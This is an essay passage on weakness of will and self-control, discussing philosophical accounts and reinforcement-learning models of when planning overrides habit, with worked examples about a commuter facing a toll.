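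In a well-known counterexample, J. L. Austin imagines a college dinner where an ice-cream bombe has one segment for each person, and he takes two. He does not lose control or snatch at the dish. People often give in to temptation, he wrote, "with calm and even with finesse". But Hare's view is still worth taking seriously, because if judging an option best had no special connection with action, choosing a worse one would be no odder than picking up a stone that isn't the roundest. An account of weakness of will therefore has to explain both how judgement normally guides action and how it can fail to.

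Davidson tried to keep all three claims. He argued that an "all things considered" judgement is conditional, of the form "given these reasons, x is better than y". Action follows from an unconditional judgement, which simply ranks one option above the other. Dewey, in *A Dual Systems Theory of Incontinent Action*, writes the conditional judgement as (x > y, r), where r is the set of reasons, and the unconditional one as (y > x). The two do not contradict each other, so the commuter can judge that road B is better given the toll, the time and the bread, yet conclude unconditionally that road A is better and act on that.

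This solution leaves out the harder case of people acting against their unconditional judgement, which Davidson's first two claims still rule out. Haas (2018), in *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will*, quotes the philosopher Robert Dunn, who considers whether people can do this the central question. Another difficulty, raised by Dewey, is that if the conditional judgement never causes action directly, it seems to be an accident when people do what they judge best.

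Dewey replies with a *default-interventionist* theory. System 1, which is fast and works through desires and urges, controls action by default. When there is a high risk that it will do something the person would not endorse, a feeling that something is wrong can prompt the slower System 2 to intervene. System 2 does so through imagination, which creates new desires and urges in System 1. The commuter might have to picture herself paying at the booth before her judgement about the toll could affect what she does. If System 2 reaches the right conclusion but does not create a strong enough urge, she turns into road A against her better judgement.

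### Giving control to the most accurate method

The philosopher Julia Haas explains action against one's better judgement without treating any decision process as the default. In *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a Brains Blog roundtable, she proposes replacing the philosophical notion of desire with reward and value. In her account, planning, cached values and Pavlovian responses each begin to evaluate the options, and each comes with an estimate of its accuracy in the current situation. The process with the highest estimated accuracy gets control, even if another predicts a higher value.

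Haas takes her example of a failure caused by cached values from Davidson. A man in bed realises he has forgotten to brush his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed and sleep, but he gets up and brushes them. Suppose planning gives staying in bed a value of 8 and brushing a value of 5, while his cached values are 3 for staying and 6 for brushing. Haas's rule gives control to the more accurate set of values, even though the highest value, 8, is for staying in bed. He has gone to bed thousands of times, and his cached values have nearly always served him well at that hour, so they get control and he brushes his teeth.

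This removes the inconsistency by changing the principle that connects judgement with action. Under the new principle, people try to do whatever the method in control assigns the highest value. If judgement comes from planning, as Haas assumes, someone can act against her judgement whenever another method has control. Haas also expects the man to feel free, because the cached values are his own.

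She adds that this form of weakness should correct itself, since a few bad nights would lower the cached value of getting up. That seems less plausible for people who fail the same way for years. A smoker gets relief within seconds and the harm decades later, so experience may never lower the cached value of a cigarette. If the response is a value-free habit, bad results would not weaken it.

Agnes Moors, a psychologist in the Brains Blog roundtable, disputes the example. She thinks the man has two goals, to stay comfortable and to protect his teeth, and that he is strong-willed because the long-term goal wins. Haas replies that he does not seem to be working out the consequences as he gets up. Moors answers that a goal can guide behaviour unconsciously, and that a thought experiment cannot reveal what he represents. Devaluation could help test her account. If a dentist had told him that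 brushing that night would damage a new filling, and he got up to brush anyway, it would be hard to maintain that he was protecting his teeth.

Zina Ward, another contributor, objects that Haas's condition is too broad. Ward imagines someone who sets out for a friend's birthday party but drives to work on autopilot. The learned response is in control and she does not want to go to work, yet she is absent-minded rather than weak-willed. To exclude this case, Haas would need an account of what makes an action intentional, which the arbitration rule does not provide.

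Haas explains Austin's dessert example differently. She suggests that the bombe is so attractive that it triggers a Pavlovian response early in his search of the decision tree, and that this response cuts off the branch where he leaves the second segment alone. He still foresees the bad results of eating the segment, but has no alternative left to compare them with. Since nothing hurries him, he can take it calmly.

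The experiment Haas cites found that people stopped searching branches of a decision tree that began with a large loss. Her explanation of Austin's case extends this finding to large attractions. However, if the search has dropped the option of leaving the segment alone, Austin no longer seems to judge that option better, so he isn't acting against his judgement. Haas answers that the options a person is aware of may differ from those his decision systems are using. But she had assumed that judgement comes from planning, and here the planning no longer includes the option he supposedly judges best. She could say that he remembers a verdict he reached before he saw the dessert. That would mean planning doesn't produce his judgement when he acts, so she would need to revise her assumption.

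### Reactions that persist against belief

The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the term *alief* in 2008 for a reaction that can persist even when the person believes it is unwarranted. In one of her examples, visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon believe that the glass will hold them, yet some tremble and hang back. An alief combines an impression of the situation (a long drop), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (get off). These arise together, and learning that the glass is safe does not remove them, although it would remove a belief that the glass was dangerous.

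Alief explains how the commuter can feel drawn to the bakery sign while her opinion of road A stays the same. It doesn't by itself explain weakness of will, which involves acting intentionally. Visitors who tremble on the walkway don't do so intentionally. If a visitor judges that she should cross, is able to, and still chooses to turn back, the alief explains what tempted her but not why she acted on it.

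Some critics of the term "alief" object that impressions, feelings and action tendencies often occur separately, so naming the combination adds little to describing each part. The term also covers states that respond to different treatment. A fear of heights, a cached value and a value-free habit can all conflict with belief, but repeatedly paying the toll would directly weaken only the cached value. The term is most useful for describing a failure before anyone knows which process produced it.

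### Blocking the strongest desire

People sometimes resist temptation, which creates a similar puzzle. Philosophers use the term *synchronic self-control* for the ability to intentionally refrain from what one most wants to do at that moment. If people always act on their strongest desire, nobody has this ability.

Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith argue that self-control doesn't require any action. Their example comes from a children's story in which Frog and Toad cannot stop eating cookies. If the two are disposed to think of cookies as lumps of fat at the right moment, the thought lets their desire for health produce a desire to stop. Alfred Mele describes a more active form of self-control. In his example, Ian wants to keep watching television more than he wants to paint the shed, but telling himself to get up takes very little effort. Once he has said it, his attention may shift to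 the shed, or he may obey out of habit.

Chandra Sripada thinks both accounts leave out ordinary willpower. A man afraid of a Labrador may hold still for several minutes while it sniffs his feet, wanting to run the whole time. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, also by Haas, illustrates Sripada's explanation with the example of Sally, whose strongest desire is to eat a slice of key lime pie. Her judgement that she should not eat it starts a regulatory process that blocks the desire, so she does not eat the pie, even though her desire for it remains stronger than her motivation to refrain.

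Sripada can say this because he does not attribute the force of the regulatory process to the judgement that started it. Similarly, someone too weak to lift a gate may be able to press the button that raises it. A critic could reply that Sally's power to block the desire is part of the strength of her motivation to refrain, in which case she did act on her strongest motivation.

In the Brains Blog roundtable, Sripada attributes the blocking to a faculty of will, which he identifies with what psychologists call cognitive control. He relies on experiments such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word while suppressing the urge to read it. They answer correctly more than 95% of the time. He argues that resisting a craving consists of longer, skilled sequences of such acts of suppression, although a craving for pie plainly differs from the urge to read a word.

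Sripada also explains failures of self-control by proposing that the brain unconsciously estimates whether control is worth the effort. A man who has had a terrible day may think of his young son and judge that he should not smoke. His mood and craving don't change that judgement, but they influence the unconscious estimate, and he decides to light a cigarette. He could have resisted, so Sripada calls this weakness rather than compulsion.

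Haas replies that arbitration rules out this kind of blocking. Once one method wins control, the others switch off. If the craving wins, planning has switched off and cannot start a regulatory process. If planning wins, the method in control assigns the highest value to refraining, so Sally acts on her strongest motivation after all.

The first half of this reply depends on the winner-takes-all rule. Suppose instead that control is shared and the choice follows a weighted average. The craving gives eating a value of 9 and refraining a value of 2, while planning gives eating 3 and refraining 8. With equal weights, eating averages 6 and refraining 5, so Sally eats. If her judgement leads her to concentrate on her reasons, and this raises the weight on planning to 0.7, eating falls to 4.8 and refraining rises to 6.2, so she refrains. Planning was active throughout, so it could help bring about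 the change.

The second half does not depend on the rule. Haas could say that Sally's strongest motivation is the one with the highest combined value, which is now to refrain from eating the pie. Sripada could say it is the one she would have acted on without regulation, which is to eat it. They would agree about what happened to her and disagree only about how to measure the strength of a desire.

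Haas acknowledges alternatives to her rule, including one that weighs speed against accuracy and one that combines cached values with mental simulation. She also allows that methods can exchange information, but says they do so before the final competition. Hardwick's forced-response experiment counts somewhat against the idea that control is settled by a single, early decision, since people seemed to prepare the old and new responses at the same time. But the experiment tested which key people pressed, so it does not show that they can block a craving in the same way.

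Haas accepts that people can resist temptation. Arbitration can happen repeatedly, and the man with the Labrador may stay still because planning wins each time. On her account, people can control even very strong desires, but not a desire that has already won arbitration. She recommends that people learn how arbitration works and use it. For instance, the commuter might leave from another exit to make the evening drive unfamiliar, so that her cached values would seem less reliable.

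### When the judgement changes

Perhaps nobody in these cases acts against a judgement that she still holds. Richard Holton argues that weakness of will is usually a failure to keep a *resolution*, an intention that someone forms to withstand a temptation she expects. Suppose the commuter resolves in the morning to take road B. At the fork she tells herself that she has had a hard day and the toll is small, and decides that road A would be best after all. Holton calls this change *judgement shift*. She then does what she judges best, but her mistake is to give up the resolution too easily, for the kind of reason it was meant to withstand.

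A formula for how people value delayed rewards shows how this could happen without any new information. In *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward of size A after a delay of D has the present value

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Suppose a dessert at dinner is worth 4 and a good night's sleep, which begins two hours later, is worth 6. Let k be 1 per hour. Ten hours before dinner, the dessert is worth 4/11, or 0.36, and the sleep 6/13, or 0.46, so the diner plans to skip dessert. At dinner the dessert is worth 4 and the sleep 6/3, or 2. Her preference reverses three hours before dinner, when both are worth 1. Someone who discounted both rewards by the same fixed percentage for every hour of delay would never change her mind.

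Nora Heinzelmann, writing for Brains Blog, points out that such models treat the chosen option as the preferred one, so they can't describe a diner who orders dessert while sincerely judging that she should not. They also have trouble explaining why children wait for a second marshmallow and then give up, since it should become more attractive as the remaining wait gets shorter.

Neil Levy uses research on dopamine to explain judgement shift. In monkeys, dopamine neurons respond strongly to an unexpected reward, but after learning they respond to the signal that predicts the reward. Drugs raise dopamine directly, so they keep seeming better than predicted however often someone takes them. A cue for the drug then produces a large prediction error in a person who has resolved to abstain. The brain can remove the error by changing how it represents the situation, so that she comes to judge that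 she should take the drug this time. Levy suggests that ordinary temptations have a weaker version of this effect, though he calls the idea doubly speculative.

Sripada objects that this changes the subject, because the puzzle concerns people who still hold the judgement they are acting against. Levy replies that he sees no good evidence that such people exist. Someone who says "I knew I shouldn't be doing it" may be reconstructing what she thought, since people have to interpret their own minds and often do so badly.

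Henden's *Addiction, Compulsion, and Weakness of the Will* offers three observations against this view. Some people relapse with little awareness of what they are doing, so a change in considered judgement is an unlikely cause. Others struggle to resist even while obtaining or taking a drug. Some keep taking a drug they are convinced is a disaster for them, even though they get no pleasure from it and have no withdrawal symptoms.

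The relapses without awareness are weak evidence for the classical puzzle, because they may not be intentional. The struggles are more relevant, but the evidence for them relies on the kind of report that Levy distrusts. Henden therefore turns to experiments by Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, which suggest that drugs can make someone "want" what she does not "like". He infers that a person can pursue what she judges worse. This follows only if judging an option best involves liking it, and people often judge it best to visit the dentist even though they don't like going. The experiments make action against judgement more plausible, but they do not show it directly.

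If even one of these struggles is what it seems to be, judgement shift can't explain every failure, though it probably explains many. But the commuter's case would differ from the one that opened this section, because the commuter would not be using planning at the fork to try to override the learned response.

### Competing goals

Moors also sees a conflict, but between two goals. She rejects the default-interventionist view because it assumes that planning is slow and effortful, which leaves simple stimulus-driven responses in control whenever someone is tired or stressed. She argues that planning can be automatic too, that the two processes often run in parallel, and that planning should usually determine the action because it is automatic and also adjusts to circumstances. She cites the weak laboratory evidence for human habits in support.

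Suppose a smoker values relief from stress at 5 and good health at 50. She is 90% sure that a cigarette will bring relief, but thinks that refusing this one has only a 2% chance of saving her health. The expected value of smoking is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and that of refusing is 0.02 × 50 = 1, so she smokes even though she values health ten times as much as relief. If she repeats the calculation for every cigarette, she may ruin her health even though each choice looked sensible.

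Planning can also go wrong. The smoker may not have thought of an easier way to reduce stress, or may overestimate how bad withdrawal will be. Moors cites evidence that smokers do overestimate withdrawal, and doing so could make them give in sooner.

A risk in Moors's account is that an investigator can always suggest one more hidden goal. She answers that researchers can test each suggestion by satisfying the suspected goal another way. For example, if they suspect that someone uses drugs to relieve distress, they can relieve the distress by other means.

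Using competing goals to solve the puzzle has a more serious problem. If the smoker judges that she should refuse, all things considered, her judgement already takes account of the relief and the small effect of one cigarette. The calculation that favours smoking must be a different one. Moors accepts that the goal that determines action may not be the one a person consciously judges strongest. But she then has to explain why the two evaluations differ and why the unconscious one controls action, which is much the same question Davidson asked.

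In the forced-response experiments, practised responses often won when people had little time. This also complicates her claim that planning should win when both processes compete. Her prediction fits better when people have a second or more, as they do in most everyday cases of weakness of will.

### Addiction and the effort to resist

Addiction is a hard case for all these accounts because it can look like both compulsion and choice. Henden argues that most people with addictions have not lost the ability to refrain. In a treatment called contingency management, patients usually give urine samples three times a week and earn a voucher for each one that shows no drug use. The vouchers increase in value with each clean sample and reset after a failure. More patients stay abstinent with this treatment than with traditional counselling alone, and it is hard to see how vouchers could work on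 people who couldn't respond to reasons.

But Henden does not think that people with addictions are weak-willed in the ordinary sense either. People usually criticise someone for weakness when she has made less effort than would be enough for most people. Many people with addictions try at least that hard and still fail repeatedly. Henden thinks a malfunction of the will makes resistance unusually difficult for them, though not impossible.

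He locates the malfunction in attention. In a version of the Stroop task, people with addictions are slower to name the ink colour of words related to their drug than of neutral words, while other people show no such difference. The usual interpretation is that the drug words capture their attention. People with addictions might instead be slow because they are trying to suppress thoughts of the drug, but eye-movement studies also suggest that drug pictures attract their gaze. This bias may fill a person's thoughts with reasons to use the drug until her judgement changes, as Levy proposes, or it may drive her behaviour while she still judges that she should abstain.

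Henden explains the second possibility partly by *ego depletion*, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs out with use. Several large attempts to replicate ego depletion have failed, and Levy has lost confidence in his earlier account of weakness, which was based on it. Without depletion, attentional bias can still explain why a person with an addiction needs more effort to resist than most people do, but it explains less clearly why a determined person gives in after resisting for some time.

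### Are the divisions real?

Most of these explanations divide the mind into parts that can disagree. Davidson himself came to think in 1982 that explaining irrationality required such a division. Ward warns that these explanations are only as sound as their divisions. She observes that automatic processes are not always fast, unconscious and efficient, and that many of these features come in degrees. Even control has more than one meaning. A person may be able to stop a process once it has started but not change its result, or the reverse.

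The objection applies most strongly to default-interventionist accounts and to Henden's, because they group several such features into two types of process. Haas defines her systems by how they calculate value, which avoids some of the problem. But Miller and colleagues put cached values and planning in one system and value-free habits in another, so her divisions may also be wrong. Haas concedes this, but expects current models to at least lead to better ones. Levy's account doesn't require a division between judgement and action at the moment of choice, but it depends on a disputed theory of how the brain handles prediction errors.

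Ward also thinks these divisions suggest the wrong remedy. If failure means that planning has lost control, the obvious advice is to deliberate harder. She argues that it is often better to deliberate less, because deliberation gives people a chance to invent excuses. Someone who wants a vegetarian meal, for example, may do best to read only the vegetarian part of the menu. This does not refute Haas or Sripada, since a person can plan in advance when to avoid deliberating.

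### Does an explanation show that the action was irrational?

Some philosophers hold that an account of weakness of will must preserve its irrationality. Ward asks whether a mechanistic account can do this, since a causal explanation may make the failure look like any other event in the brain. Haas seems to accept that result. She regards weakness of will as a by-product of everyday decision-making rather than a breakdown.

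A sensible way of making decisions can still produce an irrational action. Suppose that relying on cached values at the fork leads to the better choice on 95 evenings out of 100, while planning does so on 90. If the commuter cannot tell the evenings apart, relying on cached values is the better rule, even though it sometimes fails. But on the evening of the toll, she knows that her cached value is out of date. A rule that cannot use this knowledge might still be the best her brain can manage. Even so, philosophers call her action irrational because it conflicts with her own judgement about what she has most reason to do.

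The mechanism affects whether that criticism applies. If she turned without noticing, she made a slip. If her judgement changed at the fork, her action agreed with it, and any irrationality lies in how easily she gave up her resolution. If she had a second goal that she did not recognise, she may have been mistaken about her reasons rather than weak. An investigator therefore needs to know both what she judged best when she acted and which process controlled the action.

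An investigator could find out by asking her at the fork which road another driver in her position should take. If she recommends road A, her judgement has probably shifted. The question could make her reconsider, so the investigator should ask it on only some evenings and compare her choices with those on the other evenings. The table gives the predictions that would distinguish the accounts. Some of them follow from the proposed mechanism, but its proponent has not made them.

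| Account | What she would say as she acts | What she would do | What she would regret | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas, cached values | "The other option is better" | Repeat a familiar choice until bad results lower its value | Failing to use what she knew | Direct experience of the results, or a change that makes the situation unfamiliar |
| Haas, pruned options | "This will turn out badly" | Take the tempting option calmly | Failing to consider the alternative | Settle the choice before seeing the temptation |
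| Gendler | "I know this reaction makes no sense" | React to the cue despite her belief | Letting the reaction guide her | Practise a different reaction, or change the cue |
| Sripada | "I shouldn't, and I could stop" | Give in when control seems too costly | Not making the effort | Practise control, or make it more worthwhile |
| Levy and Holton | "This time it's for the best" | Follow her new judgement | Changing her mind | Avoid the cue, and don't reopen the decision |
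| Moors | "I shouldn't", or a reason that hides the other goal | Stop if something else meets that goal | The cost to the goal that lost | Meet the competing goal another way, and correct false expectations |
| Henden, on addiction | "I'm trying to stop" | Relapse around drug cues despite serious effort | Failing again | Remove cues, redirect attention, and reward abstinence |

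## Working out whether planning is worth its cost

The commuter shouldn't necessarily plan her route every evening, even if an investigator shows that a cached value drives her turn. On most evenings road A is better, and she gains nothing from the effort of confirming it. Before planning, she needs some estimate of how much it is likely to help.

### The value of planning for one trip and for several

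Planning helps only if it changes what she does. If she concludes that the learned response was right, she takes the same road as before and has paid for the thinking. If she concludes that the other road is better, she gains the difference between the two. She bears the cost in either case, so

value of planning = P(planning changes the action) × average gain when it does − cost of planning

Suppose the toll applies only on certain dates and to certain cars. The commuter has read the notice but hasn't worked out whether the toll applies to her this evening, and the effort of doing so would count as a loss of 1 on the scale she uses for journeys. If the toll applies, road A is worth 2 and road B 7, so switching gains 5. If it doesn't, she stays on road A and gains nothing. If the chance that the toll applies is p, the value of planning for this trip is 5p − 1, which is positive only if p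 is above 20%.

At a 5% chance, the expected gain from planning is 0.25, which is less than its cost of 1, so she should take road A without planning. At 80%, the expected gain is 4, or 3 after subtracting the cost.

These figures count a single trip. With a learning rate of 0.1, the commuter who relied on cached values paid the toll five times before she changed roads. If planning once would avoid all five bad trips, it gains 25 when the toll applies. Even a 5% chance of the toll then gives an expected gain of 1.25, which is more than the cost of planning, so she should plan after all. Someone who judges each trip separately will plan too little when the same situation recurs.

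The longer calculation assumes that the toll applies on all five evenings or on none, and that she remembers her conclusion. It also depends on how slowly the learned response would change. At a learning rate of 0.5, she would switch roads after one bad trip, so planning would spare her only that trip and the expected gain would again be 0.25. If she acts from a value-free habit, tolls do not weaken it, and one plan could spare her far more than five bad trips.

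Both calculations assume that planning gives the right answer. Suppose instead that she misreads the notice one time in ten, whether or not there is a toll. At a 5% chance of a toll, she expects to gain 0.05 × 0.9 × 5, or about 0.23, by avoiding it. But she expects to lose 0.95 × 0.1 × 3, or about 0.29, by leaving road A when it is free. Planning for a single trip would make her worse off on average, even if it took no time or effort.

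The formula also compares planning only with the learned response, but she may have a third choice. If the chance of a toll is 80%, she could take road B without working out whether there is one, which is worth 7. Working out the answer first is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 6.6. Planning is better than following the cached value here, but taking road B without planning is better than both.

### The value of a computation

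The formula is a simple case of a theory that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed for choosing which computations a computer should perform. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the basic idea to 1968, when James Matheson applied the economics of information to computation and the statistician I. J. Good independently suggested using the same idea to control search in chess. Russell and Wefald later treated thinking itself as a series of decisions. At each point, an agent can perform one more computation or stop and act.

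*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and take the action that currently looks best. For a computation that will certainly be the last, this comes to

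value = E(value of the best action afterwards) − value of the best action now − cost

At a 5% chance of a toll, road A is now worth 10 − 8 × 0.05 = 9.6. If the commuter first works out whether the toll applies, she can expect 0.05 × 7 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.85. The difference is the same 0.25 as before.

Thinking usually takes several steps, and looking ahead over every possible series of steps can take more effort than the original decision justifies. Russell and Wefald therefore tried valuing each step as if it were the last. This shortcut tends to end the thinking too early because people and machines often need more than one step to reach a different decision.

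Suppose the toll applies only if the notice lists both tonight's date and the commuter's type of car. Each has an independent 35% chance of being listed, and each takes effort worth 0.2 to check. If she checks only the date and finds it listed, the chance of a toll rises to 35%, but Road A is still worth 7.2, so she would still take it. The same is true if she checks only the car. Under the shortcut, which values each check as if it were the last step, neither check has any value, so she never starts. But there is a 0.35 × 0.35, or 12%, chance that both are listed, and the two checks together have an expected gain of 0.61. She makes the second check only if the first item is listed, so the expected effort is 0.27, and planning is worthwhile.

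Hay and colleagues proved that the shortcut may stop too early but never continues when the best possible strategy would stop, provided the agent's probabilities are right. They also proved that the best strategy's expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. At a 5% chance of a toll, perfect information is worth 0.25, so if each step cost 0.1, the commuter should take no more than 2.5 steps on average. A single decision can exceed this limit, because evidence can keep returning to an even balance, and a perfectly rational agent may then spend more on deciding than the decision is worth.

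Russell and Wefald showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that valuing each search step as if it were the last is untenable in general, but the shortcut can still be useful. Their Othello program used it and soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. Both programs judged positions in the same way, so the advantage came from better choices of which positions to examine.

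### How uncertainty and lost time could settle the matter

The commuter's calculation used a known chance of a toll. An animal has no such number, so it needs another way to estimate whether planning would change its action. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed that cached values could provide the estimate. In their model, the agent stores an average value for each action and a measure of that value's uncertainty.

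Learning the exact value of an action helps in two cases. The action that looks best may turn out to be worth less than the expected value of the second best, or an action that looks inferior may turn out to be worth more than the expected value of the best. In either case, the gain is the difference between the two values. The agent weights the gain for each possible true value by its probability, and the total is the value of perfect information (VPI).

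The cost is the reward that the agent could have earned while it was thinking. If R̄ is its average reward per unit of time and τ is the time that planning takes, the agent plans when

VPI > R̄ × τ

Suppose the commuter earns an average reward of 0.02 per second and needs 5 seconds to think about a road, so planning means giving up 0.1 in reward. If the uncertainty in each cached value follows a bell curve, the model gives the results below. The numbers are illustrative, and the VPI is the same for both roads.

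| Situation | Cached averages, A and B | Standard deviation of each | VPI | Cost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little practice | 10 and 7 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | Planning |
| Long practice | 10 and 7 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | Cached values |
| Long practice, close options | 10 and 9.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 | Planning |

When she has had little practice, road B could easily be better, so planning is worthwhile. With more practice, her uncertainty shrinks until there is almost no chance that planning would change her choice. But if the two roads are nearly equal, the remaining uncertainty is enough to make planning worthwhile. The decision to plan also depends on how much reward she could earn in the meantime. At 0.06 per second, she would give up 0.3 in reward by thinking, so she would rely on cached values in all three situations.

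Keramati and colleagues first tested the model on the devaluation experiments with rats. Their simulated animal had to press a lever and then visit a food tray to earn a reward of 1. After either 40 or 240 rewards, they changed the food's worth to −1 in the animal's model of the world and stopped delivering it. After 40 rewards the animal was still planning and cut its pressing at once, but after 240 it had long since stopped planning and kept pressing. As the food failed to arrive, its average reward fell, so it gave up less by taking time to plan. The cached values of its two actions also moved closer together, which made planning more useful. After a delay, the animal began to plan again.

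In one experiment, rats chose between two levers that earned different but equally valued foods. Even after extensive training, they pressed less for a food once the experimenters had devalued it. The model reproduces this because the cached values of the two levers stay close together. Keramati and colleagues predicted that a habit would form if one food were clearly better than the other, but nobody had tested this when they wrote.

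The model also fits data on how long people and animals take to choose. Rats in a maze often stop at a junction and look back and forth between the paths, and they do this less as they learn. Dolan and Dayan add that rats that pause more in this way learn better, so the pauses seem useful. In another experiment, people learned by trial and error whether to touch a screen when a picture appeared. They were slow to respond while learning the rule, faster once they knew it, and slow again after the experimenters reversed it. The time they took to complete the movement did not change, which suggests that the delay came from thinking.

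The model fits other findings less well. When people are new to a task, their response time rises with the logarithm of the number of options, whereas in the model it rises linearly. The failed attempts to create habits in people through long training are a more serious problem. The model could accommodate them if those participants lost very little by thinking, but someone would have to measure that loss.

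The model's biggest limitation is that it calculates the VPI entirely from cached values, which a notice about the toll does not change. On the first evening of the toll, an experienced commuter who has read the notice would still have a VPI of 0.0004, so she would pay the toll without planning. This is one possible explanation of how someone can know a fact and fail to use it. But people sometimes do override a practised response as soon as they hear of a change, and Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't explain how. The model also assumes that planning always gives accurate answers, so in a completely new task it would make an animal plan even when the animal had no knowledge to plan with.

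### Do people plan more when it pays?

Raising the reward to see whether people plan more is a useful test only in a task where planning earns more, and in the standard two-step task it doesn't. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) found in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* that simulated agents earned about the same in that task whether they planned or relied on cached values. The chances of payment change slowly and stay between 25% and 75%, and a single win or loss reveals little about them. A planner therefore knows how to reach each situation but has a poor idea of which one is worth reaching. Among 197 people who did the task, those who planned more did not earn significantly more.

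Kool and colleagues designed a version of the task in which planning earns people more points. Each trial starts in one of two places, and from either one a person can take a spaceship to either of the same two planets. The planets give points directly, and the number of points drifts over time. A planner who finds a planet that gives many points knows how to return from either starting place, but a learner with cached values has learned only about the spaceship it took. Among 184 people, the correlation between planning and earnings was 0.55, compared with 0.10 in the standard task.

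*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017) added stakes. At the start of each trial, a cue showed whether points would count once or five times. The researchers estimated how much each person planned on a scale from 0 (cached values alone) to 1 (planning alone). In the new task, the median among 98 people rose from 0.65 at low stakes to 0.87 at high stakes. The average change was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, but unlikely to be due to chance.

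Another 100 people did the standard task with the same fivefold stakes. Their median rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but the average change was close to zero and well within chance, so planning increased only in the new task, where it earned more. The stakes still affected choices in the standard task. As in the new task, people more consistently chose the option they valued more when points counted five times.

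This result is difficult for Keramati's model. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, point out that the model bases the benefit of planning on uncertainty in cached values, which changing the stakes does not affect. Multiplying the VPI by five on high-stakes trials would make the model predict more planning in the standard task too, because it assumes that planning gives perfect information.

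Other differences between the two tasks complicate the comparison. The standard task has chance transitions, and Feher da Silva and Hare's work suggests that many people misunderstand the task. Some participants may have wanted to plan more when the stakes were high but not known how.

If people weigh benefits against costs, they should also plan less when planning is harder. Kool, Gershman and Cushman tested this in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (2018). On easy trials, people chose among three spaceships that flew directly to three planets. On hard trials, they first chose between two space stations, each of which led to a further choice of spaceships. People could reach any planet on every trial, so the available rewards were the same. The average planning score among 98 people was 0.70 on easy trials. On hard trials, it was 0.50 at the first choice and 0.71 at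 the second, when only one step was left.

People might have been unable to plan two steps ahead in the two seconds they had, so in a second experiment Kool and colleagues gave 102 people ten seconds and more practice with the routes. They also added occasional trials on which one planet was marked with a diamond worth 200 points, when an ordinary planet gave at most 9. Participants made the correct first choice on about 90% of these trials. Even the 54 who never made a mistake on them planned less at the start of ordinary hard trials than on easy ones, though they could clearly plan a route when enough was at stake. However, on diamond trials they already knew which planet to reach, whereas on ordinary trials they also had to compare the planets. The experiment therefore doesn't fully establish whether they planned less because they were unwilling or because planning was harder.

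Higher stakes may not help people overcome every kind of learned response. In *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, people learned whether to press a button for each of several pictured gems, with the same fivefold stakes on half of the trials. Participants took longer to respond at high stakes, but their Pavlovian tendency to press when they could win and hold back when they could lose did not weaken. A larger toll might therefore make the commuter think about her route without making her less drawn to the bakery sign.

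### The cost of deciding whether to plan

Calculating the value of planning itself takes thought. If planning takes effort worth 1 and working out whether to plan takes just as much, the commuter saves nothing by deciding not to plan. She could first ask whether that calculation is worthwhile, but answering would also take effort, as would deciding whether to answer, and so on without end. Kool and colleagues raise this problem of *infinite regress* against models in which the brain calculates the value of information before each choice.

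Keramati and colleagues had tried to avoid this regress by making the calculation quick. Their agent updates its averages and uncertainties after each action, so at the moment of choice it only has to put stored numbers into a formula. This ends the regress because the agent always makes the calculation, without first deciding whether to. They assume that a brain could also do this quickly, which may not be true even though the formula is short.

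Another reply is that agents learn from experience when to think. *Learning to Select Computations* accepts that finding the best series of computations is usually intractable, and presents an algorithm that learns an approximation. The value of the information from a computation lies between two quantities that are easier to estimate: its value as a last step, and the value of perfect information. In the example of the date and the car, these were 0 and 0.61. With practice, the algorithm learns how to combine such estimates into a good rule, and it can then apply the rule without solving the whole problem again. (Engineers now train language models to decide when to plan in a similar spirit.)

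Kool and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism for people, in which the brain stores a *controller value* for each method: the average reward the method has earned in this kind of task, minus the effort it takes. The brain would then only have to compare two stored numbers to choose a method. This could account for the stakes experiments. Suppose someone has learned that planning earns 0.3 points more per trial than caching and takes effort worth 1 point. Planning is not worthwhile at normal stakes, but at fivefold stakes it earns an extra 1.5 points, which is more than the effort is worth. In the standard task the learned advantage is about 0, so multiplying the stakes by five does not make planning worthwhile.

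Past experience affects how much people plan, as we would expect if they learn when planning is useful. In a task like the one with two planets, planning is most useful when the starting place changes often, because values cached from one place don't help in the other. People whose starting place changed often during training planned more in a later test than people whose starting place usually stayed the same.

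However, people do not seem to learn the value of planning very precisely. In a third experiment on hard and easy trials, Kool and colleagues changed the rewards so that planning no longer earned anything extra. Over 200 trials, a learner who accurately estimated the value of planning should have largely given it up. The average planning score was still 0.61 on easy trials and 0.47 at the start of hard ones. Participants may have learned too slowly, or they may have relied on a lifetime of tasks in which thinking ahead helped. The lower score on hard trials suggests that they were sensitive to the effort of planning even though they had not learned that it brought no benefit.

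A controller value is also a cached value, so it can become outdated in the same way. Suppose that after years of free trips, the commuter values following her learned response at 10 and planning at 9, because planning leads to the same road and its effort subtracts 1. When the toll starts, she therefore still follows the learned response. At a learning rate of 0.1, her first toll lowers its controller value to 9.2 and the second to 8.48, so on the third evening she plans and takes road B, having paid the toll twice instead of five times. But a planned trip on road B is worth only 6 after subtracting the effort of planning, so the controller value of planning falls as well. After two such trips it is 8.43, just below the learned response's 8.48, so on the fifth evening she goes back to road A.

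## Choosing the rule that hands control to planning

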